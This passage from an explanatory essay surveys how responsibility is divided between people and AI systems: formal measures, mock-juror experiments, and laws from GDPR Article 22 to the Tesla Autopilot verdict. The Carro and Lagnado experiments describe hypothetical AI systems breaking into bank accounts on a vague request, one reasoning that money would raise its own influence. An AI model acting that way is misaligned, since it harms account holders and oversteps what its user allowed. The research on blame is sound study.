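The reasonableness measure compares the expected value U of the chosen action with that of the best available action. It equals e^U(chosen) / e^U(best), so the best action scores 1 and much worse ones score close to 0.

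In Douer and Meyer's example, a signal is present in 20 percent of cases. A system reports a signal, and its output alone implies a 72 percent chance that the signal is real. The operator's own reading implies a 1 percent chance. Together they imply 8 percent, so the operator rejects the alert. The signal turns out to be real, and the mistake has serious consequences. By these measures, the operator supplied 79 percent of the information and acted entirely reasonably, because rejecting the alert would be a mistake in 8 percent of such cases.

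The same steps apply to the seven-year-old's case, here with invented numbers. Suppose that one child in ten is in danger, that three of the 70 unflagged reports concern such a child, and that the risk would be 25 percent given the teacher's description alone. The risk is then 4 percent given the advice alone and 12 percent given both. The worker's information makes up 45 percent of the total. With the earlier losses of 9 for a missed injury and 1 for a needless visit, the expected loss is 1.07 for closing the report and 0.88 for investigating. The reasonableness of closing is e^(−1.07) / e^(−0.88), or 0.83.

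That last figure depends on the units used to count losses. If the office had counted the same losses in units a tenth the size, as 90 and 10, the reasonableness of closing would have been 0.16 instead of 0.83. The order of the two actions would be the same, but closing would look like a blunder rather than a near tie. The information share has a different weakness, which is that it describes what an ideal reasoner would have made of the evidence. It would still be 45 percent if the worker had closed the report without reading the teacher's words.

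### How an effect runs through later choices

When decisions come in sequences, an action affects the outcome partly by changing what other people and systems do next. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system recommends treatments, and a clinician can override them. Suppose the AI recommends one treatment and the patient dies, and a calculation shows that a different recommendation would probably have saved the patient. The other treatment isn't necessarily better, because the clinician might have distrusted it and replaced it with something else that worked.

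To isolate the effect through the clinician, Triantafyllou and colleagues first work out what the clinician would have done if the AI had made the other recommendation and both had reacted freely from then on. They then imagine that the clinician took those actions while the AI made all its actual recommendations. The clinician-specific effect is the difference between this imagined version and what really happened.

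A companion paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, by Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), uses such mixed versions to split up the total effect of an action. In one simulated case, the treatment failed after the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had overridden it and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82 percent chance of success.

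In the mixed version, the patient still gets the ventilator at step 10, but afterwards the clinician and the AI act as they would have after the override. The likelihood of success is then about 37.4 percent. So later choices by the clinician and the AI account for 37.4 of the 82 points, or 45.6 percent of the effect. The other 44.6 points, or 54.4 percent, come from how the different drug would have changed the patient's state.

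The order of the steps matters. Keeping all the later choices as they were and changing only the treatment at step 10 could give a different effect through the patient, and the two parts might not add up to the total. Triantafyllou and colleagues show such a mismatch in a simulated delivery game. They define the patient's part so that the two parts always add up to the total, which is convenient but makes 54.4 percent one of two defensible answers.

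#### Dividing the later choices

The 37.4 points are the joint effect of the clinician and the AI. Their separate effects usually do not add up to this joint effect, because what one does changes the value of what the other does. In the simulations, the gap was as large as 95 percent.

Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the joint effect using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's total result among its members. The rule adds the members one at a time, records how much the total changes when each joins, and averages each member's changes over every possible order. Suppose, as an invented example, that the effect is 10 points through the clinician alone and 16 through the AI alone. If the clinician joins first, the clinician adds 10 points and the AI adds the other 27.4 of the 37.4-point joint effect. If the AI joins first, it adds 16 and the clinician adds 21.4.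 The averages are 15.7 for the clinician and 21.7 for the AI, which sum to 37.4.

Shapley shares always add up to the total effect, are zero for a party that changes nothing, and are equal for parties that contribute equally. Calculating them exactly requires the effect of each party alone and of every combination of parties. That means three effects for two parties and 1,023 for ten, although approximations exist.

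The researchers suggest that such shares could help assign blame more precisely. A clinician can foresee how a drug will affect a patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will respond to an override. If the clinician does not have to answer for the AI's part, they get 73.5 percent of the blame for the action at step 10 instead of all of it. The remaining 26.5 percent is the share of that action's effect that comes from the AI's part in later choices, not a share of responsibility for the whole treatment.

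In simulations, the part of the effect that came through the clinician's later choices shrank as the clinician accepted recommendations more readily, and it was zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation.

#### What makes the counterfactual computable

It is uncertain what would have happened after an override, because the simulation's transitions are partly random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of patients like this one recover on a ventilator and 70 percent on vasopressors. This patient was put on the ventilator and did not recover. Based on these percentages alone, the chance that vasopressors would have worked is somewhere between 50 and 100 percent. It is 50 percent if everyone who recovers on the ventilator would also recover on vasopressors, and 100 percent if everyone who doesn't recover on the ventilator would recover on vasopressors.

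Triantafyllou and colleagues settle this by assuming noise monotonicity. In the example, each patient has a hidden luck number from 0 to 100, and more luck never leads to a worse result under either treatment. Patients recover on the ventilator if their number is above 60 and on vasopressors if it is above 30. This patient's number must be 60 or less, so the chance of recovery on vasopressors is 30 in 60, or 50 percent. Triantafyllou and colleagues also assume that luck at different steps is independent.

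Records of what happened cannot refute noise monotonicity, because any such records will fit some model that satisfies it. The 82 percent and everything calculated from it therefore depend on an assumption about events that never occurred. The method could instead report a range, as Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest for future work, but then the shares would no longer add up exactly.

### Errors the AI should have flagged

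In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) instead start from what the AI should have done. They object that methods using the Shapley value equate contribution with blame, so whoever contributes more to a task gets more blame. They argue that an AI should also be held responsible for failing to meet a standard, whatever its actual effect.

They consider routing, in which a system passes a case to a person only when it is not confident. They measure the overall blame for using the system by how much the error rate rises compared with a person working alone, and reduce that figure if the system saves money. For a particular error, they ask whether the person alone would also have made it, which would make it "inevitable", and whether the AI flagged the case for the person to decide.

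| Would the person alone have made the same error? | Did the AI flag the case? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The person who decided |
| Yes | No | The AI, and whoever designed the flagging rule |
| No | Either | The AI, and whoever designed the flagging rule |

In the middle row, the AI did not ask the person, but asking would not have prevented the error. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin still assign responsibility, because an AI should always consider whether asking might help.

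Under routing, the seven-year-old's report never reaches the worker in the invented office, so the worker is not responsible, whether or not she would have opened it. Since a tool cannot bear legal or moral responsibility, in practice the responsibility lies with the manager who set the threshold and the tool's developers.

The researchers tested the scheme on a set of chest X-rays, with a weaker image model as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor. The AI made 158 errors. The "doctor" would have avoided 73 of them and made the other 85 too. The AI flagged only two of those 85, so the scheme assigns 156 of the 158 errors to the AI and the designers of its flagging rule. These results show that the AI was overconfident, but they are weak evidence about real doctors, because none took part.

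The scheme does not account for automation bias. An AI may flag a case and show the doctor its wrong guess, leading the doctor to a mistake they would not have made alone. Under the definitions, this error is avoidable and the AI and its designers are responsible, even though the AI did ask and the doctor made the decision. The paper's second test also departs from its own definition. In that test, GPT-4, an older language model, graded school essays with a human grader, and blame was calculated as the shortfall from perfect agreement with the reference grades. Two human graders would not have agreed perfectly either, so some of that shortfall is not due to the AI.

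### What each measure can and cannot show

The answers in this table come from the examples above, so they concern different people and cases and are not comparable with one another.

| Measure | What it takes in | Question | Answer | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share (Douer and Meyer) | The tool's outputs and the actions taken, over many cases | How much of the variation in actions does the tool's output leave open? | 0.47 for a person who departs at random in 10% of cases | Counts noise as a contribution and careful agreement as none |
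| Share of the information (Douer and Meyer) | What the tool and the person each had to go on in one case | How much of the best estimate came from the person? | 45% for the child-protection worker | Is the same whether or not she used her information |
| Reasonableness (Douer and Meyer) | The best estimate and the losses from each mistake | How close was the action to the best one? | 0.83 for closing the report | Changes with the units of loss |
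| Effect decomposition (Triantafyllou and colleagues) | A causal model of the patient, the clinician and the AI | Through whom or what did one action affect the outcome? | 45.6% through later choices, 54.4% through the patient's state | Depends on an assumption that no record can check |
| Flagging scheme (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin) | What the person alone would have done, and whether the AI asked for help | Who should answer for this error? | The AI and its designers for 156 of 158 X-ray errors | Overlooks the person's part when the AI's output misleads them |

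## How people assign cause and blame

Jurors deciding who should pay for a child's broken arm rely on ordinary ideas about causes, and are unlikely to calculate a degree of responsibility. The voters and officials who influence how governments regulate algorithms rely on ordinary ideas too, and philosophers and computer scientists test their definitions of a cause against them. To study these ideas, researchers usually give people a vignette, a short invented story about an accident, and ask them to rate each party, often on a scale from 0 to 100.

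### An AI system that hacks a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with people in the UK and the US. The first had 50 participants and the others had about 160 each. In the basic vignette, a user asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system breaks into hundreds of accounts at a bank. Participants rated how far the user and the AI each caused the losses, how much blame each deserved, and how well each could have foreseen the result. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution. Participants gave the AI a causal rating of 80 and the user 42.

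The second experiment varied how much Brown had decided. When he told the AI to get the money by breaking into that bank, his rating as a cause was 82 and the AI's was 62. When he set only the goal and the AI chose the means, his rating was 51 and the AI's was 80. In a third version, Brown only mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI concluded that money would increase its own influence. His rating was then 48 and the AI's was 78. The ratings depended a good deal on who chose the means, but the AI's rating was about the same whether or not it had also chosen the goal.

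The third experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human broke into the accounts.

| What happens | Human's rating as a cause | AI's rating as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 82 | 62 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 84 | 56 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 93 | 27 |

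The same act counted for more when a person did it than when an AI did. A human scored 93 for choosing to hack the bank and 82 for ordering the hacking, while an AI scored 80 and 56 for the same acts.

The fourth experiment added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the developer's security tests had shown that the system could attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer at 78 and 82 as a cause, although it was far removed from the hacking. Adding the developer lowered Brown's rating, significantly when he had asked only for money, even though in the new story he also left the system unsupervised. The AI's rating hardly changed.

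In the last experiment, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, participants rated the tool 78 and the language model 69. Brown's rating fell to 25, from 51 in an earlier experiment, although his conduct was the same. The experiments recruited different people, and the later groups were older on average (about 45, compared with 38), so part of the difference could come from who took part.

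### Drivers and their cars

The best-known experiments on shared control concern cars. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described cars with a main driver and a backup whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine, and a pedestrian died in every story. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup steered into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing, much as in the Tempe crash.

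When only the backup made a mistake, people blamed the backup, whether human or machine. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), reports that in the first experiment, which had 786 participants, a human backup who wrongly swerved got an average rating of 87 and a machine that did so got 84. The ratings combine blame and causal responsibility because people answered the two questions similarly.

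| Both drivers make a mistake | Main driver | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Human with a machine as backup | 78 | 53 |
| Machine with a human as backup | 57 | 73 |
| Two machines | 68 | 69 |

The machine's rating was 11 to 15 points lower when it shared the car with a human, although it did the same thing in both cases. Participants had rated humans and machines as equally competent, so a low opinion of the machine's driving does not explain the difference.

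In the team's first experiment, the human's rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's when both had made mistakes. In later experiments, the gap was 11 points when 375 people read the stories as realistic newspaper articles, and 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may be too lenient with carmakers and suggest that federal rules may be necessary. The 2.6-point gap is statistically reliable but so small that it only weakly supports the warning.

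In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), 198 participants were given stories about cars with only one driver, either a human or a machine, and they blamed machines more than humans for the same mistakes. The presence of a human who could have stepped in seems to lower a machine's share of the blame.

People may blame a human who had little chance to step in. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment about a car that drives itself without trouble for a long time, then suddenly asks the driver to take over, and crashes. Each of the 250 participants read one of five versions, in which the driver had been attentive, browsing the car's entertainment system or daydreaming. Participants recognized that a distracted driver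 was less able to prevent the crash, but they did not hold that driver less responsible. They also held a daydreaming driver about as responsible as one who had chosen to browse. In the researchers' model, the car's responsibility rating was about 65 points lower than the driver's, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points lower.

A similar pattern appears in office work. In four experiments reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), about 1,800 people considered a two-member bank lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the human, so they were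 not simply trying to avoid blame.

### Doctors who reject the computer's advice

Doctors, unlike drivers, usually receive advice they can weigh. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited 2,000 US adults as mock jurors. Each read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation to give either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual one. The patient was harmed in every case. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less risk of liability.

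Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They also repeated it with 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
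| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

In all three groups, a doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose fared worst. A doctor who rejected advice to give an unusual dose gained no advantage, even though they then gave the standard dose.

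These experiments had no group in which the doctor worked without AI, so they can't show whether following AI advice reduces the blame on doctors or rejecting it increases it. An experiment about radiologists, published in NEJM AI in 2025, included such a group. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 participants evaluated a lawsuit against a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share who sided with the patient.

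| What the mock jurors learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, disagreeing with a correct AI raised the share who sided with the patient by about 17 percentage points. Agreeing with a mistaken AI lowered it by six points, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.33). This supports the idea that people who depart from advice risk more blame, but not that following it protects them. If jurors reasoned the same way about the seven-year-old, the advice to close the report would do little by itself for the worker's defence. Showing how rarely low-scoring reports end in injury would help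 her more.

The same research group then tested whether the order of work matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants read that an AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist had ruled it out. When the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7 percent sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 percent when the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand without AI. The experiment doesn't show whether the second look or the independent first opinion caused the difference. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the serious consequences of disagreeing with AI encourage radiologists to agree with it, and that patients then go through unnecessary follow-up tests.

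### Where the machine's share goes

An AI system can't pay compensation, so it matters where jurors put the blame they would like to give it. The newest experiment, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026), asked 199 US participants to divide the fault in two scenarios among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. A third of them gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told participants that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. The AI's share often went to the victim and the user.

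In the final phase, a live calculator showed participants how their percentages would translate into compensation. Some learned of a legal rule under which a small change in fault can cause a sudden jump in what someone pays. This rarely changed how they divided the fault. Those who changed their answers tended to justify the change with a new argument or a new assumption about the facts, not with the rule.

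### Where intuition parts from the formal tests

In the vignette where Brown orders the hacking, participants thought the losses almost equally unlikely without him (24 out of 100) and without the AI (22). Both are but-for causes, with a degree of responsibility of 1, yet participants rated Brown 20 points higher than the AI as a cause. People can therefore answer the but-for question when asked and still judge causes by something else. When Brown asked only for money, participants thought the losses much less likely without the AI (19) than without him (41), and they also rated the AI as more of a cause.

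A party's degree of responsibility stays the same when a story gains another but-for cause. But participants rated Brown lower when the story included the developer, even though they could have given every party 100. In the car stories where both drivers made mistakes, either one could have saved the pedestrian, so both have a degree of responsibility of 1. Participants still rated the human higher than the machine.

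The mock jurors' verdicts on doctors concern whether the doctor took enough care, not causation. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm. The same final report has the same effect on the patient whether the radiologist read the images once or twice, so jurors who treat the two radiologists differently are not misapplying the but-for test.

### Autonomy, norms and foreseeability

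Perceived autonomy, or how free a party seems to have been to act otherwise, best explains why people blame humans and machines differently. It fits the results of the bank experiments, in which an AI that followed orders got less of the blame but a human who followed an AI's orders did not. Nyilasy and colleagues measured perceived autonomy directly and found that people saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague. This difference statistically accounted for the extra responsibility people gave the human, while whether they thought the AI had a mind did not. The evidence is weaker than an experiment that varied autonomy would give, because the study varied whether the colleague was a human or an AI rather than autonomy itself. Carro and Lagnado did vary autonomy, and found no difference between an AI that chose only the means and one that also chose the goal.

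Norms explain other results. People rate a party as more of a cause when it breaks a rule, which fits the ratings of the developer who skipped the safety tests and the driver who wrongly swerved. But norms can't explain why Brown got a higher rating than the AI when he ordered the hacking, since both took part in a crime.

Ratings of foreseeability usually rose and fell with ratings of cause and blame. But when Brown ordered the hacking and the developer had ignored its own tests, participants thought the developer was best able to foresee the losses and still blamed Brown most. None of the three explains why people held drivers responsible for crashes they could hardly have prevented.

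### How far the findings reach

Participants in these experiments read a few paragraphs in which the facts were already settled, and most answered alone online, whereas real jurors hear days of evidence and opposing experts and then argue with each other. Small changes to a story could also affect judgments. For example, Carro and Lagnado point out that someone who tells an AI to hack a bank might be testing its security, which participants might judge differently. Most of the samples came from the US or the UK, and the shrinking gap between drivers and cars shows how much the choice of sample and presentation can affect the size of a result.

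Views may also change as people get used to AI. Tobia and colleagues predicted that jurors would become more favourable to doctors who accept AI advice as its use spread. Among US adults, however, the penalty for rejecting, rather than accepting, advice to give the standard dose fell from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023, although the overall pattern held, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasize. The two surveys used different panels, so the change may not reflect a shift in opinion. Both also predate the AI systems that doctors and jurors use now.

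## How the law assigns decisions and fault

If the seven-year-old's parents went to court, a judge might have to settle whose decision it was to close the report and who caused the broken arm. Different bodies of law govern these two questions. Data-protection statutes and similar rules place duties on anyone who lets a machine decide about people, such as telling them that it did or letting them contest the result, even if nobody is injured. Tort law, the civil law of compensation, determines who pays for an injury.

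### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. It can break this rule even if nobody complains. Someone subject to such a decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

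An organisation might try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign each result. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, made that harder. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender turned a woman down after getting negative information about her from SCHUFA, so she asked SCHUFA to give her access to her data and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

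The court found that the score met all three conditions in Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay, and the calculation was automated. The score also affected the woman significantly, because the German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always leads banks to refuse a loan. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the score itself counts as the decision.

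The court's main reason was that any other reading would leave the woman unable to get an explanation. If only the bank counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its calculation, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA produced the score.

In the invented office, the judgment would make the score, rather than the worker's later choice, the legally decisive act. Both the credit agency and the lender then have duties, as the law firm Bird & Bird points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The ruling did not ban credit scores. It left the German court to decide whether a national statute authorised them. That court doubted that it did, because the statute regulates the use of scores and not their creation.

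According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a German site on constitutional law, the score counts as a decision because of the referring court's finding about refusals. SCHUFA's legal duties therefore depend on how its customers use its scores. If banks began to read applications closely and often lent to people with low scores, the same scoring could stop counting as a decision. The Court of Justice did not say how often a lender must follow a score to draw "strongly" on it.

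A high overall rate of agreement with a tool can be misleading. Suppose a bank's tool advises refusing two applicants in 100, and a loan officer lends to all 100. She agrees with the tool 98 percent of the time, but its advice to refuse never takes effect. The relevant question in the SCHUFA case was how often a low score led to a refusal, so a court would need the rate for unfavourable scores alone.

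The invented case differs from SCHUFA because the office runs the tool itself. Parents could ask one body for all the information, so half of the court's argument does not apply. The other half still does, since an office should not escape the safeguards by adding a step that changes nothing. The preamble to the GDPR also says that solely automated decisions of this kind should not concern a child.

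### Four other tests

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence because the judge had seen his risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose method is secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely stay in the community. It also required reports containing the scores to warn judges about the scores' limits. Loomis lost, partly because the trial judge had said the sentence would have been the same without the scores.

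A judge who matched the tool in 98 of 100 cases could claim each time that the decision would have been the same without it. The record could not disprove this, because agreement with the tool does not show whether it influenced the judge. Asking what the judge would have done without the tool is the right test in principle, but the main evidence is the judge's own account.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. This classification matters less than in the EU, because the Act permits most solely automated decisions as long as the organisation informs people and lets them comment, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The Act keeps tighter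 limits on decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. A child-protection tool that used parents' mental-health diagnoses, as Allegheny County's could, would probably come under those limits.

California's privacy regulator wrote rules for technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A tool counts as substantially replacing a person unless that person knows how to interpret its output, reviews that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A worker who agrees with the tool on 98 of 100 reports passes this test if she reads them all, but fails it if she clicks "approve" without reading, even if she has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, have until January 1, 2027 to comply. The rules cover only businesses,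 so they would not apply to a county office.

Colorado takes the opposite approach and starts from the tool's influence. The state's 2024 AI act never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026, two months before it was due to start (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On May 14 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions from January 1, 2027. A legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could still delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

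The new law covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending". The law still applies when a person is involved in the decision. If the result is unfavourable, the organisation must explain the tool's role in plain language within 30 days. People can then correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review", as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to change the decision. They must also look at the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not default to that output.

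The definition of influence is unclear when the careful worker would have made the same choices without the tool. In the causal sense, the tool's output affected no outcome. But the law lists recommending as a way of affecting an outcome, which suggests that showing her the advice is enough to count as influence. The state's attorney general may settle this by adopting presumptions and examples.

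The law also exempts systems that only summarise information for a person to review and do not produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. If a language model summarised the teacher's report and did not mention the missing coat, the summary could change the worker's choice as much as a score of 9 did. The developer could still argue that the exemption applied because the summary contained no inference.

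It's unclear whether Colorado's law applies to child protection. The law covers "essential government services and public benefits", but the Colorado General Assembly wrote it mainly for people who are refused something they applied for, such as a job, a loan or a benefit, whereas families usually want to avoid a child protection investigation.

The table compares two workers who each agree with the tool on 98 of 100 reports, supposing that each test applied to their office.

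| Test | What the result depends on | Worker who reads every report | Worker who clicks through |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, after SCHUFA | Whether the decision, or a score it draws strongly on, is automated | Probably allowed, if low scores alone don't settle cases | Probably banned unless an exception applies |
| *Loomis* | Whether the score determined the result | Allowed | Not allowed, but hard to prove |
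| United Kingdom | Whether a person was meaningfully involved | Not solely automated | Solely automated, so safeguards apply |
| California | Whether the tool replaced the person's judgment | Outside the rules | Inside the rules |
| Colorado | Whether the output affected the outcome | Probably covered | Covered |

The 98 does not settle the answer in any row. Four of the tests require some knowledge of how the worker reached her choices. An office can collect this by recording what she opened and how long she spent, or by hiding the advice on some cases at random. Colorado's law may require less of this knowledge, depending on how the attorney general interprets the law.

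### From cause to liability

Someone claiming damages usually has to prove two kinds of causation. The first is but-for causation, which is hard to apply in some cases, such as when either of two refusals would have been enough to cause the injury. The second, proximate cause, limits liability to causes closely enough connected to the injury. The parents' decision to move to the town was a but-for cause of the child's injury there, but no court would hold the estate agent liable.

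These limits depend largely on foreseeability. A later act by someone else breaks the chain of causation if it was so unexpected that holding the first party liable would be unfair. Suppose a fault in the invented tool turns a family's records into zeros and the score falls from 16 to 9. If the worker follows the resulting advice, she is using the tool as its developers intended, so her choice does not break the chain. If the screen showed a different family's name and she closed the report anyway, the developers could argue more strongly that her mistake replaced theirs as the legal cause.

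The standard of proof is a further problem when a tool advises on many cases, because civil courts generally require plaintiffs to show that causation is more likely than not. In the invented office, there was a one in 13 chance that the advice changed the worker's choice on a typical closed report. If 13 families with such reports sued the developers, the advice would have changed the choice in about one case, but no family could prove that it was theirs.

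In the United States, the child's parents would also have to show that the office had a duty to protect the child. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), a Wisconsin county had left a boy with his father despite repeated reports that the father was beating him. The father then beat the boy so badly that he caused permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not require the county to protect the boy from his father. State law can still allow a negligence claim, though public agencies often have immunity.

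### A fatal crash with Autopilot on

Courts have more experience with cars than with child-protection tools, and a recent Florida case shows how they treat cases where both a person and a machine fail. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo with Autopilot on. The system steered within the lane and controlled the speed, with a limit of 45 miles an hour on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator, raising the speed to 62. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing near it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

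In its pre-trial ruling, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the evidence on both sides. Tesla argued that McGee was the only legal cause of the crash. He had told the police that he looked down and ran the stop sign, and he accepted that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that drivers without Autopilot also get distracted by phones, that other drivers have run the same stop sign, and that McGee might have dropped and reached for his phone in any car.

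The plaintiffs replied that Autopilot's design had made McGee's inattention likely. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on this two-lane country road. In three months, the system had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often got it back by stopping, shifting into park and driving on. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, yet it gave no audible warning and did not brake. McGee said he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

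Judge Beth Bloom let a jury decide. Under Florida law, the plaintiffs had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injuries, and an injury can have several proximate causes. Bloom accepted that no design change would guarantee that McGee left his phone alone, but held that the plaintiffs did not need certainty to reach a jury. She treated a person's lapse as something a design can make more or less likely. The plaintiffs argued that the defect had helped to cause McGee's lapse, whereas in the double refusal at the child-protection office, the worker and the tool failed independently.

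In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found that the defect and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm, the law firm Hanson Bridgett reports. It assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. The damages against Tesla totaled $242.57 million, according to the trade site CarComplaints. Of this, $200 million was punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victims. The remaining $42.57 million was Tesla's 33 percent share of $129 million in compensatory damages.

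The jury's percentages compare how badly each party behaved, and they have to add up to 100 because someone has to pay each dollar of the damages. Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up this way, and could be 1 for both McGee and Tesla.

The division of fault matters even more when the injured person was partly at fault. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, and in most states a driver with 67 percent of the fault would collect nothing. In those states, a driver with losses of $1 million and 49 percent of the fault would get $510,000. A jury that shifts a few points of blame from the car to the driver can therefore leave the driver with nothing, so drivers stand to lose money if jurors blame the human more than the machine, as mock jurors tend to do.

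In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked that court to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. Based on Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, that cap would be about $128 million. Business groups also objected, in a brief that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) describes as opposing a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

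The victims' side answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot misled McGee (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla again argued that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending then, so the case shows what one judge and one jury accepted but does not yet establish a settled rule.

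### Presumptions for the injured person

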